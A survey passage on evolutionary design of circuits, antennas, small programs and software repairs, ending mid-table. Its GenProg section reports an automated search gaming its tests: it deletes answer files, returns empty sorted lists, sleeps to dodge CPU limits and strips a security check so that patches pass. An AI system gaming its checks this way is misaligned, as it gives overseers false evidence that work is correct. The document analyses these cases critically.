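Whitley and colleagues blame the loss of the XC6200 chip for the end of experiments on FPGAs. They disagree with retrospective accounts that put more weight on slow evaluations and the difficulty of scaling up. The loss of the chip probably does explain why the experiments stopped so abruptly. But Whitley and colleagues also report that simulation dominates evolutionary circuit design because manufacturers need results that don't depend on one device, and a replacement for the XC6200 would not have changed that need.

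### Recent attempts to repeat it

Students at Cornell didn't have the old Xilinx chip, so they programmed a modern FPGA to behave like it, as Hackaday reports in *Yo Dawg I Heard You Like FPGAs* (2019). This reproduces the old chip's logic but not the electrical peculiarities that Thompson's circuit depended on.

Whitley and colleagues instead used the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA whose configuration format others had reverse-engineered by 2015. The 96 blocks they used have 864 configuration bits each, or 82,944 in total, compared with Thompson's 1,800. They fixed most of these bits to make the search manageable. Using a population of 50 over 100 generations, they evolved an oscillator that reached its target frequency, though its output later wandered by up to 100 Hz.

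Whitley and colleagues then loaded the oscillator onto three other chips of the same model. It produced nothing on two and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped. After being refrigerated at 7 °C, the circuit took several minutes to start working. These results confirm that the portability problem exists on modern chips. They evolved the circuit on a single chip, so this isn't evidence against Thompson's remedy.

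Even a conventional design behaves somewhat differently from chip to chip. The same team designed a simple ring oscillator by hand, and its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz on four chips, a spread of about 6%. An engineer who knows how a circuit works can allow for such variation.

*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports an evolved tone discriminator on an iCE40. Its method allows over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches. This helps a lot when loading takes most of the time, as it did for Whitley and colleagues, who needed about 3.5 seconds per candidate. It would not shorten the five seconds of tones in Thompson's test.

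### The antenna that flew

Evolved antennas have transferred to the physical world much better. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe one for NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, which consisted of three satellites weighing about 25 kg each. The antenna had to fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and 15 cm across and weigh less than 165 g. Between 40° and 80° from the vertical, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. It also had to reflect little power back into the radio at both the sending and receiving frequencies.

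Like Koza's circuits, each candidate was a tree of construction instructions. One instruction added a straight piece of wire of a given length, and three others changed the direction of the next piece. The program built one arm from these instructions and made three rotated copies to complete the antenna. An electromagnetic simulator then calculated its performance.

The search tried to minimise a score that was the product of three numbers. One measured reflected power, one measured how far the signal strength was from its target, and one counted the directions in which the signal was too weak. The first number penalised designs heavily if they failed the reflection requirement, less if they just met it and not at all if they beat it comfortably. This kept the search from improving a property that was already good enough. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report also running a second search, in which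 a list of numbers described each antenna. According to SpaceNews, the initial design took about ten hours of computing time.

NASA had also hired a contractor, who designed a conventional antenna with four helical wires. Each satellite needed two antennas. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, a pair of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one of each achieved 80%, and a pair of evolved antennas achieved 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five months for the contractor's, a modest saving in labour. The efficiencies were measured on real antennas, which is better evidence than a simulated score, but they come from the team that evolved the antenna and cover only one rival design.

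While the first evolved antenna was undergoing flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed some signal directly overhead, where the four-armed design had none because the signals from its arms cancelled out. The team switched to a single arm and ruled out branching wires, which had been hard to make precisely enough. They also changed the score to reward an even signal in all directions around the satellite, because it would be spinning, and set the target signal two decibels above the minimum to leave some margin.

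The team had a new antenna within a month, and tests in a radio-absorbing chamber confirmed that it met the requirements. It flew on 22 March 2006 as one of the mission's antennas. Linden and colleagues call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

The quick redesign is probably the best argument for the method in this case, but people had to recognise that four symmetrical arms could not work and that the workshop couldn't make the branching designs accurately.

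### Why antennas suit the method

A short list of lengths and angles can describe a wire antenna without branches. Small changes to these usually cause small changes in the signal, so a partly successful design can lead to a better one. The requirements are numbers that a simulator can calculate and a laboratory can measure. The physics of radio waves around a wire is well established. Linden and colleagues say evolutionary design can help wherever simulators are fast and accurate enough.

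The simulator also prevents the problem Layzell had. A simulated antenna cannot use a soldering iron or a particular transistor, because neither is in the simulation. Every copy should then perform much like the design, as long as the simulator is accurate and the workshop can make the shape. But the search cannot discover any effect that the simulator leaves out.

The same team designed an antenna element for a NASA communications satellite, using a fixed list of numbers to set the size and spacing of a row of crossed wires. Evolutionary search combined with simpler hill climbing found one design that met two specifications. The original plan had called for two different elements to meet them.

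### Machine-designed radio circuits since 2024

Radio chips contain metal structures that guide, filter and combine signals, and at very high frequencies their exact shape matters a great deal. Designers have traditionally shaped them by adjusting a standard template. An abstract for a 2026 IEEE conference talk lists "population-based metaheuristic" methods, which include genetic algorithms, among the older ways of doing this.

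In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (2024), Karahan, Liu and colleagues at Princeton worked backwards from the desired behaviour to the shape of a metal structure. They trained a neural network to predict a structure's behaviour from an image of it. The training data came from conventional simulations, according to MathWorks, whose software the group used. The trained network can replace the slow simulator in the design loop. The group had complete amplifier chips made by a standard industrial process.

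Simulating candidates takes more computation than any other step in evolutionary design, and a trained network can reduce the number of simulations needed. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Metasurfaces Spanning Multidimensional Light Field Control and Free Space Computing*, a 2026 review of surfaces patterned to control light, notes that a conventional search must start again for each new target and run full simulations every time. The simulations used to train a network can serve many designs. In *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* (2026), a network evaluated the candidates, a search algorithm chose among them, and the researchers built and tested three of the resulting surfaces. Such a search may still favour designs whose performance the network overestimates, so the final design needs an independent test.

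The Princeton group's newer work relies on other methods, including reinforcement learning and inverse design (*End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design*, 2025) and, according to Electronics For You, diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Electronics For You also reports that the group's chips matched or sometimes outperformed the work of experienced engineers. In June 2026 Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* relayed a stronger claim by Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the group, that prototypes had beaten the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. These results support the idea that a machine can find good designs outside human templates, but they aren't further successes for genetic algorithms.

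People still have to check the output. Sengupta warns that the system produces faulty arrangements as well as efficient ones (Electronics For You, *AI Driven Design of Advanced Wireless Chips*).

### Testing a device that nobody can explain

A test shows only how a device behaved under the test conditions, but for an antenna this is nearly enough. A fixed piece of wire has no memory, so it should perform the same tomorrow as it did today unless something bends it. Engineers can measure its signal in every direction that matters, and they don't need to know why a crooked wire works better than a helix.

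The tone discriminator has feedback loops, and circuits with feedback can run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour. Evolution can't easily prevent this, because the search only has time for short tests. If a circuit fails at random once a day on average, a five-second test has about one chance in 17,000 of catching a failure. Even if a circuit ran for 30 days without a fault, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once every ten days on average under the conditions of those 30 days.

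Thompson and Layzell's incomplete explanation was more useful here than a longer test would have been. They knew that the feedback loops return to the same fixed state each time the input goes high, so errors in them cannot build up over many cycles. They concluded that sudden long-term misbehaviour was very unlikely, although they didn't know how the circuit measured time. The argument does not cover ageing, which might alter the unexplained timing effect.

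For critical uses, they also suggested putting the evolved circuit inside a simpler system that detects failures and resets the circuit. Engineers could formally verify the simpler system. This precaution can help only if someone can specify what a failure looks like while the device is running. That is easy when the output should be a steady voltage, but harder when nobody has an independent way of knowing the right answer.

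## Controlled experiments: writing small programs from examples

The circuits and antennas described so far are successes that research groups chose to report. They show what evolutionary search can do, but not its failure rate. Benchmarks of small programming tasks give a better idea of how often it fails, because researchers run the same search many times on every task in a fixed list and publish all the results.

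In these experiments the user supplies a set of inputs with the correct output for each, and the search must evolve a program that produces those outputs. Helmuth and Spector (2015), in *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite*, count a program as a solution only if it is right on every training example and every example in a larger set that the search never used. Many programs fail on the unseen examples. On the task of deciding whether one word contains all the letters of another, the search found 14 programs that passed every training example, and all 14 failed on the unseen ones. Because the only possible answers are true and false, a program can easily give the right answers in training without solving the task.

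### The tasks

Helmuth and Spector's suite, PSB1, has 29 exercises from introductory programming courses, such as counting the vowels in a string. By 2021, evolutionary methods had solved 25 of them. Helmuth and Kelly (2021) therefore introduced PSB2, a harder suite of 25 tasks from programming-challenge websites and their own university courses.

One PSB2 task is Fuel Cost: given a list of whole numbers, divide each by 3, round down, subtract 2 and add up the results. The evolutionary search gets only 200 examples, not this description. One example is the list [14] with the answer 2, and another is the list [30, 60, 90] with the answer 54. Another 2,000 examples test the finished program. Helmuth and Kelly recommend a budget of 60 million program executions per run, which is enough to test 1,000 programs on 200 examples for 300 generations.

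Helmuth and Kelly considered more than 75 programming exercises and left out those that seemed too hard, as well as any that their own system solved in more than 60% of runs, so the tasks are not a random sample.

### How PushGP writes a program

That system is PushGP, which evolves programs in a language called Push. Push keeps a separate stack for each type of data, such as whole numbers, text or lists. A stack is a pile of values: each instruction takes what it needs from the top and puts its result back there. For example, the program "input, 3, divide, 2, subtract" with the input 14 works like this:

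| Instruction | Stack of whole numbers afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| input | 14 |
| 3 | 14, 3 |
| divide | 4 |
| 2 | 4, 2 |
| subtract | 2 |

If a mutation deletes the 3, the stack holds only one number, so "divide" does nothing and the program returns 12. The answer is wrong, but the program still runs and gets a score. Another stack holds the instructions that have not run yet. Push programs repeat or skip steps by using instructions that rearrange this stack.

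In Helmuth and Kelly's experiments, a run starts with 1,000 programs, each a random list of up to 250 instructions. The computer records each program's error on every training example. For numbers, the error is the distance from the right answer; for text, it is the number of single-character edits needed to correct the output. The computer makes each child from a single parent by inserting random instructions and deleting others, without crossover. When a program passes all the training examples, the computer removes instructions that make no difference and tests the shortened program on the unseen examples.

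For the Fuel Cost problem, the search chose from 117 instructions, constants and inputs. The shortest solution used nine of them, and there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible lists of that length. Each run tested at most 300,000 programs, yet 50 of the 100 runs succeeded. These figures exaggerate how rare solutions are, since many different programs solve the problem, but selection clearly helped the search a great deal.

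PushGP solved 13 of the 25 tasks at least once in 100 runs. Success was closely related to the size of the program needed. For the three tasks that PushGP solved at least half the time, the shortest solutions found had 9 or 10 instructions. For the other ten, they had between 11 and 33, and PushGP succeeded in fewer than 10 runs on each of eight of these tasks. The two exceptions were Fizz Buzz and Twitter, which require fixed words or sentences as output that the researchers had supplied. The shortest solution found is only a rough measure of difficulty, particularly when PushGP found only one or two solutions.

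### Why lexicase selection keeps specialists

PushGP's choice of parents has a large effect on these results. Tournament selection adds up each program's errors and favours the lowest total. Lexicase selection never computes a total. Each time it needs a parent, it does the following:

1. It puts the whole population in a pool and shuffles the training examples.
2. It takes the first example and discards every program that does worse on it than the best program in the pool.
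3. If more than one program is left, it repeats this with the next example.
4. When only one program is left, that program becomes the parent. If the examples run out first, it picks one of the remaining programs at random.

The table gives the errors of three imperfect programs for Fuel Cost on four examples. All divisions round down.

| Example | Right answer | First number ÷ 3, minus 2 | Sum ÷ 3 | Sum ÷ 4 |
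| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [14] | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| [9] | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| [30, 60, 90] | 54 | 46 | 6 | 9 |
| [300, 600] | 296 | 198 | 4 | 71 |
| Total error | | 244 | 14 | 82 |

The program that uses only the first number has by far the worst total, so it would lose any tournament against either of the others. But it is the only one of the three that is ever exactly right, which happens on lists with one number. Under lexicase selection, it becomes the parent whenever a one-number list comes up first, which is half the time. "Sum ÷ 3" becomes the parent the other half. "Sum ÷ 4" comes second on every example, so it never becomes a parent. The first-number program is worth keeping because it has the right calculation and lacks only a loop that applies it to every number in the list.

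Something similar seems to happen in real runs. *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector, 2019) describes a run whose last generation contained 45 solutions, all children of one parent. Both that parent and the grandparent ranked in the worst quarter of their generations by total error. To check that this was more than an isolated case, Helmuth and colleagues removed the programs with the worst total errors before each round of selection. Lexicase selection then solved fewer problems and kept a less varied population. They had expected little effect on tournament selection, which rarely picks such programs.

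Helmuth and Spector solved 13 of the 29 PSB1 tasks with tournament selection and 22 with lexicase selection. On one text-editing task, successes rose from 8 to 51 in 100 runs. They changed only the selection rule and kept the same cap on program executions, so this is good evidence that the rule caused the gain.

### Testing on fewer examples at a time

Researchers have also tried to reduce the computation needed to evaluate each program. Down-sampled lexicase selection uses only a random subset of the training examples, redrawn each generation. With a quarter of the examples, the same 60 million executions last for 1,200 generations instead of 300, and a run can test 1.2 million programs.

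In *Problem-solving benefits of down-sampled lexicase selection*, Helmuth and Spector (2021) used this method on PSB2 and solved 17 tasks, compared with 13 for standard lexicase selection. According to Helmuth and Kelly, down-sampling produced only small numbers of solutions to the four tasks that their own 100 runs had missed. The search examined four times as many programs and gained occasional success on a few more tasks.

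A random subset can also leave out an important kind of example for several generations, and *An Exploration of Exploration* (2021) warns that programs specialized in those examples may die out in the meantime. Boldi, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection*, try to avoid this by choosing examples that differ. They treat two examples as redundant if the same programs solve both. To save computation, they judge this from a small sample of the population, for instance 10 programs out of 1,000, tested on all the examples. On eight tasks from the two suites, their method worked significantly better than random subsets.

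Down-sampling has also cast some doubt on lexicase selection. Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, compared tournament and lexicase selection using only 10% of the training cases in each generation. Tournament selection did about as well as a version of lexicase selection and ran considerably faster. One possible reason is that changing the examples every generation also keeps the population varied, which had been an advantage of lexicase selection. However, Geiger and colleagues were fitting formulas to numerical data, where a slightly wrong answer is still useful. Their result is a good reason to repeat the comparison on PSB2, where it may not hold.

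### PushGP and GPT-4o

In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) compared PushGP with GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. They ran PushGP 100 times on each PSB2 task, with 1,200 generations, a population of 1,000 and down-sampled lexicase selection. They also sent GPT-4o 100 separate requests per task for each of three kinds of prompt: examples only, the English description only, and both. GPT-4o had to answer each request with one Python function, and success again meant passing every training and unseen example.

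The averages and the counts of tasks solved at least half the time in this table come from adding up the published success rates.

| | PushGP, examples | GPT-4o, examples | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, text and examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved at least once in 100 attempts | 17 | 15 | 13 | 18 |
| Tasks solved in at least half the attempts | 5 | 5 | 11 | 14 |
| Average success rate over all 25 tasks | 18% | 23% | 44% | 54% |
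| Successes on Fuel Cost | 56 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Successes on Camel Case | 1 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Successes on Twitter | 56 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Hernandez and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, and the first row supports that conclusion. But in that row, a task counts as solved if only one of 100 attempts succeeded, and four of PushGP's 17 tasks had exactly one success. If the true success rate on such a task is 1%, another 100 runs would have a 37% chance of producing no successes, so repeating the experiment could easily give a total of 15 or 16. GPT-4o with both text and examples succeeded three times as often per attempt as PushGP, and the per-attempt rate is probably closer to what a user would care about.

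PushGP did better on some tasks when given only examples. On Fuel Cost, it found the rule in more than half its runs, while GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-4o always succeeded when it had the text description, because the description almost spells out the program. GPT-4o did better on Camel Case, which converts "camel-case" to "camelCase". Programmers often do this conversion, and GPT-4o could apparently recognise it from the examples, whereas PushGP had to assemble the procedure from scratch.

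Between them, PushGP and GPT-4o given both kinds of information solved 23 of the 25 tasks, because their strengths differ. Neither solved Vector Distance, which asks for the straight-line distance between two points. GPT-4o very likely knew that formula, and an older model had solved the task in 2021. With the text alone, GPT-4o also scored zero on all five tasks whose answers are decimal numbers. Its answers may have differed from the expected ones in rounding or format, in which case the table understates its ability.

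### Fewer examples

Writing examples takes effort because somebody has to know the right answers. Hernandez and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 training examples instead of 200. PushGP solved 14 tasks, down from 17, and GPT-4o solved 14 from examples alone, down from 15. With a description in the prompt, GPT-4o solved the same tasks as before.

The drop to 14 is weak evidence of harm, because PushGP lost four tasks and gained one, and it had solved three of the four lost tasks only once in 100 runs. The success rates on easier tasks are better evidence, and they suggest that having fewer examples hurts, but only on some tasks. Successes fell from 82 to 66 on Fizz Buzz and from 19 to 6 on Find Pair, which asks for two numbers in a list that add up to a target. On Fuel Cost they rose slightly, from 56 to 63.

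### Earlier comparisons with Copilot

The older model that solved Vector Distance was GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant then based on OpenAI's Codex. In *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021) gave it the English descriptions and counted a task as solved if any of its first ten suggestions was correct. Copilot solved 24 PSB1 tasks and 15 PSB2 tasks, while the best families of genetic programming methods solved 25 and 17.

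These totals aren't directly comparable. Copilot had about ten tries at each task, while genetic programming got credit if any run in any published paper had ever succeeded, and the PSB1 literature included 54 papers. Despite the similar scores, Sobania and colleagues judged that genetic programming was not ready to help working programmers because it took too long and needed too many examples with known answers. Its programs were also hard to read and often full of useless code, a problem called bloat.

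A later study by Sobania and other colleagues, which Hernandez and colleagues cite, found that Copilot solved 20 PSB2 tasks. PushGP solved 17 in both 2021 and 2025, and 16 of them were the same in both years.

### What would make a comparison fair

Hernandez and colleagues propose that both methods should get the same information, the same number of attempts and the same total computing power. All three conditions are harder to meet than they sound. The group's experiment aims to meet the first two and leaves the third for later work.

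PushGP may have had more information than GPT-4o, even when GPT-4o was given only the examples. In the set-up that Helmuth and Kelly published, PushGP gets the examples and also constants chosen by someone who has read the description. For Fizz Buzz, these include 3, 5 and the words "Fizz", "Buzz" and "FizzBuzz". For Twitter, which checks the length of a message, they include the limit of 140 characters and the text of each reply. Hernandez and colleagues used the same software, and if they kept those constants, PushGP's wins on Twitter were partly due to them.

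GPT-4o had a different advantage, because most of the tasks come from public websites and its training data may well have included solutions. Three of the 25 tasks are homework exercises that the researchers wrote. GPT-4o scored zero on all three from the text alone, as we would expect if it relied on solutions it had seen, but it also failed on many public tasks.

One PushGP run and one request to GPT-4o each return one program, but the PushGP run tests up to 1.2 million candidates first, while GPT-4o had to answer without running anything. A user with 200 examples could ask GPT-4o for many programs and keep whichever passes them. On Luhn, a credit-card check, GPT-4o succeeded in 7% of attempts when given text and examples. At that rate, 50 requests would have a 97% chance of producing at least one correct program. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with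 Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that uses the PSB2 training examples in roughly this way, to rank and select candidate programs.

Equal computing power is the hardest condition to apply. Helmuth and Kelly's runs took between 95 and 763 seconds per generation, depending on the task, so a full run of 300 generations lasted from 8 hours to more than two and a half days. GPT-4o answers in seconds, but only after very expensive training. Hernandez and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.3 million for training GPT-3, the much older model from which Codex descends. Counting that whole cost against one small program makes little sense, since the same model answers a huge number of other requests, but it makes more sense when asking what evolution could do with the same resources. Nobody has given PushGP computing resources anywhere near that scale, and testing four times as many programs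 improved its results only modestly, which is not encouraging.

### Newer models

All these comparisons predate the language models of 2026, so none includes a current model. Newer models would very probably beat GPT-4o when given the descriptions. It is less certain that they would also beat PushGP on tasks like Fuel Cost when given only examples, and the result would depend partly on whether they could run and correct their own programs.

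Tests of recent language-model systems tend to use much bigger programs. *SpecFirst* (2026) uses a benchmark called ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild 200 existing command-line programs, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. The agent gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, so it can produce as many input-output examples as it needs. Nearly 249,000 hidden tests then check the results. A score on ProgramBench would not be comparable with one on PSB2, where Helmuth and Kelly's runs found a solution of at most 33 instructions for every problem they solved.

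## Trials and field use: repairing and speeding up existing software

The hardest PSB2 tasks that PushGP solved needed programs of about 30 instructions, whereas commercial software runs to millions of lines. Evolutionary search can still work on software of that size if people have already written it, because the search then only has to find a small change. This approach, called genetic improvement, starts with a program that mostly works and looks for edits that fix a bug or make the program faster.

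Starting from working code makes the problem smaller in two ways. First, most of the program is already right, so the search can leave it alone. In one collection of 105 bugs, from programs that averaged more than 600,000 lines, half of the fixes by human programmers were 25 lines or shorter. Second, the search can copy code from elsewhere in the program instead of assembling it from single instructions. If a programmer forgot to check for a missing value in one function, the right check may well exist in another.

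### How GenProg looks for a repair

Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest, Claire Le Goues and their colleagues built GenProg, which repairs C programs, on both of these ideas. The user supplies the source code, a set of tests that the program passes and at least one test that it fails because of the bug. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, describe how the 2012 version works:

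1. GenProg runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. A statement that only failing tests execute gets a weight of 1. A statement that both failing and passing tests execute gets a weight of 0.1.
2. It makes 40 patches, each with one random edit to a suspect statement, which it chooses by weight. The edit deletes the statement, inserts a copy of another statement before it or replaces it with a copy. The copies always come from the same program and use only variables that exist at their new location.
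3. It applies each patch, compiles the program and runs all the failing tests and a random tenth of the passing ones. The originally failing tests count double in the score.
4. It selects parents by tournament. Crossover joins two parents' lists of edits and drops each edit with a probability of one half. Every patch then gets another random edit.
5. If a patch gets the highest possible score on the sample, GenProg runs the full set of tests. The search ends when a patch passes them all, or after ten generations or 12 hours.

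An earlier version could also swap two statements, but swaps were up to ten times less likely to succeed than the other edits, so the team dropped them. That version also stored a complete copy of the program for every candidate. For at least 36 of the 105 bugs, a population of these copies would not have fitted in the memory of the team's rented computers. Storing only the edits solved this problem. The new format and the new set of edits together raised the rate of successful repairs by 68% on ten older test programs.

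GenProg runs ten of these searches in parallel, so it tries at most about 4,000 candidates per bug. A single PushGP run on a PSB2 task could try 300,000.

### The 2012 trial

Le Goues and colleagues looked for bugs that mattered to developers by searching the histories of eight open-source programs for revisions that made a program pass tests it had failed. They found 105 bugs, in 5.1 million lines of code with 10,193 tests.

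GenProg reported repairs for 55 of the 105 bugs. A successful search took 1.6 hours on average. All 105 attempts cost $403 in computer rental, or $7.32 per reported repair. Tarsnap, an online backup company, had paid outside programmers an average of $17 for each non-trivial fix. GenProg did about as well on severe bugs as on milder ones, but slightly worse on bugs that programmers had fixed by changing many files. According to squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, GenProg won gold in 2009 and bronze in 2012 in the annual competition for human-competitive results.

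A bug counted as repaired if a patch passed the tests. Le Goues and colleagues compared only two patches with the human fixes in detail and left a study of patch quality for later. One of the two removed 17 lines of special date handling from Python, as the human fix did. A Mozilla engineer told them the price would be "incredibly cheap" if it carried over to his project, but warned that a fix had to be the right one.

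### What the patches did

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, downloaded GenProg's patches, reran the tests and compared the outputs with the correct ones.

| | Patches | Bugs with at least one such patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GenProg reported a repair | 414 | 55 |
| Correct output on every test | 110 | 18 |
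| Correct repair | 5 | 2 |

Most of the patches failed at the first check because the test software had accepted wrong outputs. PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg ran it using the patched copy of PHP. If a patch made PHP crash, the script crashed too, and GenProg's software recorded the crash as a pass. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked that the program reported a normal exit but did not check the image.

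Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 were equivalent to deleting one statement or block, or to leaving a function or the program early. Some did damage. In libtiff, a check for numbers too large to store was faulty. The tests included an input that the check wrongly rejected, but none that it should have rejected. GenProg passed the tests by removing the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the user's machine. Another patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

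Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It tries deletions, early returns and forced branches in a fixed order, without evolution. Kali found correct patches for three bugs, including the two that GenProg fixed correctly. For 27 bugs, it found patches that passed all the tests, compared with 18 for GenProg. Where Kali succeeded, it had between 737 and 1,699 possible patches to try.

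This is strong evidence against the original result. Qi and colleagues wrote a test for each incorrect patch that had passed, exposing the remaining defect, so their verdict did not depend on subjective judgment. They also noted that 36 of the 105 supposed bugs were deliberate changes to what the program did, which no repair system could be expected to guess. Even without those, two correct repairs in 69 is far below half.

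Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the test software, added new tests and repeated the searches that had produced incorrect patches. GenProg found patches for two bugs, and both patches were wrong. After the researchers added a test for each, GenProg found no patches.

### Why the search finds a wrong answer first

GenProg stops at the first candidate patch that passes every test, so its result depends on whether correct or incorrect patches are more common among those that pass. In 2016, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, two of the researchers behind Kali, counted both kinds for other repair systems. They typically found at most one correct patch per bug, while incorrect patches that passed every test were often hundreds of times as numerous. Programmers working with the same tests usually avoid such incorrect patches because they know what the feature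 is for and want to keep it.

The score also gave GenProg little guidance. Most of the 105 bugs had only one failing test, so a half-finished repair scored no better than the original program. Under these conditions, evolution does little better than random guessing. RSRepair, which used random search instead of evolution, reportedly found patches for 24 of the same bugs in fewer attempts than GenProg.

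Another explanation, from Qi and colleagues, is that GenProg may not have been able to make the right patch. A later system, SPR, could make correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only three of these were within GenProg's range of edits. Both explanations are probably true, but the second limits how much a better search alone could have achieved.

Lehman and colleagues describe three cases in which a candidate passed its tests in an even more blatant way:

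- MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which counted as being in order.
- In another experiment, the fitness function compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare against, the function gave perfect scores to that candidate and to the rest of the population.
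- A third project limited how much processor time a candidate could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes no processor time.

Each of these loopholes is easy to close once someone has noticed it. The sorting test can check that the output contains the same items as the input, the candidates can run without access to the answer files, and the limit can apply to elapsed time. But a patch that deletes a rarely tested feature is harder to notice than one that deletes every answer file, because the program still appears to work.

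### How repair research responded

Qi and colleagues wrote in 2015 that, as they understood it, the GenProg team knew about the errors in the test software and was correcting them. squaresLab's undated project page repeats the figure of 55 out of 105 and does not mention the re-examination. Le Goues also took part in research that measured the underlying problem by checking patches with a second set of tests that the repair systems had not seen. It found that the systems often fitted their patches too closely to the first set. Novice programmers did so too, and under the right conditions the automated repairs were better than theirs.

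Researchers began to report how many patches were correct as well as how many passed the tests. Many of them now use Defects4J, which *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) describes as a collection of 357 real Java bugs, each with tests that expose it. By 2019, a system that tried a catalogue of common human fix patterns had correctly repaired 43 Defects4J bugs. When its developers gave it the exact location of each bug, its patches passed the tests for 101 bugs but were correct for only 74. About a quarter of the passing patches were therefore wrong, which is much better than GenProg's record but not good enough to skip human review.

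Much of the improvement came from using more information about what good fixes look like. Prophet, a system that learned this from a large database of human patches, correctly repaired 14 of GenProg's 105 bugs. The method in *Crash-Avoiding Program Repair*, by Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury, instead generates new tests alongside the patches and discards patches that make the program crash. Since no input should cause a crash, this catches some bad patches without anyone specifying the right answer, but it cannot catch a patch that returns the wrong result without crashing.

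### Making programs faster

Speeding up a program avoids some of these difficulties. The original program already gives acceptable answers, so a researcher can compare the outputs of the old and new versions on any input, without working out the right answer by hand. Running time also provides a graded score, whereas a single test can only pass or fail.

William Langdon and Mark Harman used this approach on Bowtie2, a program of about 50,000 lines that matches short pieces of DNA to a reference genome. Their search deleted, copied and replaced lines of Bowtie2's own code. In 2015 they reported an evolved version that ran 70 times as fast as the original on average and matched the sequences slightly better.

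The 70-fold speedup applies to short human DNA sequences from one scanner used in the 1000 Genomes Project. When Langdon later compared the two versions on public synthetic benchmarks, the evolved version was at most 45% faster, and it lost up to 2.5% in accuracy on longer sequences. Much of the original gain thus seems to have come from specialization. Specialization is useful to a laboratory that processes millions of similar sequences, which could even evolve a separate version for each scanner. However, the laboratory would need to know when its data had changed enough to make the specialized version a bad choice.

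### Automatic repair at Facebook

Facebook brought automatic repair into everyday use in 2018. Its testing system, Sapienz, uses evolutionary search to find sequences of taps and other actions that crash an app. According to Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz*, Sapienz produced hundreds of bug reports a month, and developers fixed about three quarters of the problems it reported. A second system, SapFix, proposes repairs for crashes Sapienz finds. Facebook put some of its patches into production after human reviewers accepted them.

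SapFix can make a patch by undoing all or part of the change that introduced the crash. For harder cases, it tries templates that engineers wrote from past fixes. If no template fits, it uses mutation, making small changes to the statement that crashed. Because mutation is the last resort, the deployment is weak evidence for evolution as a way of writing repairs, though it is good evidence that automatic repair can be useful in a large company. Marginean, Bader and colleagues (2019) also observe in *SapFix* that developers may prefer to adapt a proposed fix, so even a fix that nobody accepts unchanged can save some work.

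Facebook soon relied more on past human fixes. Its *Getafix* announcement describes a tool that learns patterns from engineers' earlier changes and supplies suggested fixes to SapFix. Bader, Scott and colleagues (2019) tested Getafix on 1,268 bugs that engineers had already fixed. One of its top five suggestions matched the engineer's fix for 526 of them, or 41%. Its first suggestion exactly matched the engineer's fix 12% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of bug. These figures may understate how often Getafix was right, because a different fix could also have been correct.

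In 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, published results for a later system in which a language model proposes fixes for failing tests. Over three months, engineers reviewed about 80% of its proposals and merged about a quarter of the total. The merge rate is more meaningful than the share of patches that pass the tests, because a person who knew the code decided to keep each merged fix.

### Language models as the source of edits

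Language models can also write the edits in genetic improvement. In *CodeEvolve*, Borra, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at Salesforce, a business software company. The system is based on OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

CodeEvolve first measures how long each function in a running program takes and how often other code calls it. It picks functions that use a lot of time and gives a language model the code of one function, some surrounding code and the results of earlier attempts. The model may change only that function. CodeEvolve compiles each proposal, runs the tests, measures its speed and has a language model review it. If a proposal fails, the model gets the error messages and can try to repair it. Proposals that pass join the population from which later rounds start.

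Borra and colleagues applied CodeEvolve to seven functions from Salesforce's main Java codebase. These were not typical functions, because a profiler had selected them for being called often and taking a lot of computation per call. To measure the speedup, the team replayed real customer traffic in a test environment and divided the old average running time by the new one. They repeated the search with four language models and averaged the results. For comparison, they asked a language model to improve each function in a single request.

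| Function | Single request | CodeEvolve | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| filterMap | 42.31 | 90.34 | Look items up in a hash set instead of scanning a list |
| getInstanceIdMutations | 1.58 | 8.44 | Replace a loop of text-pattern searches with two simple passes |
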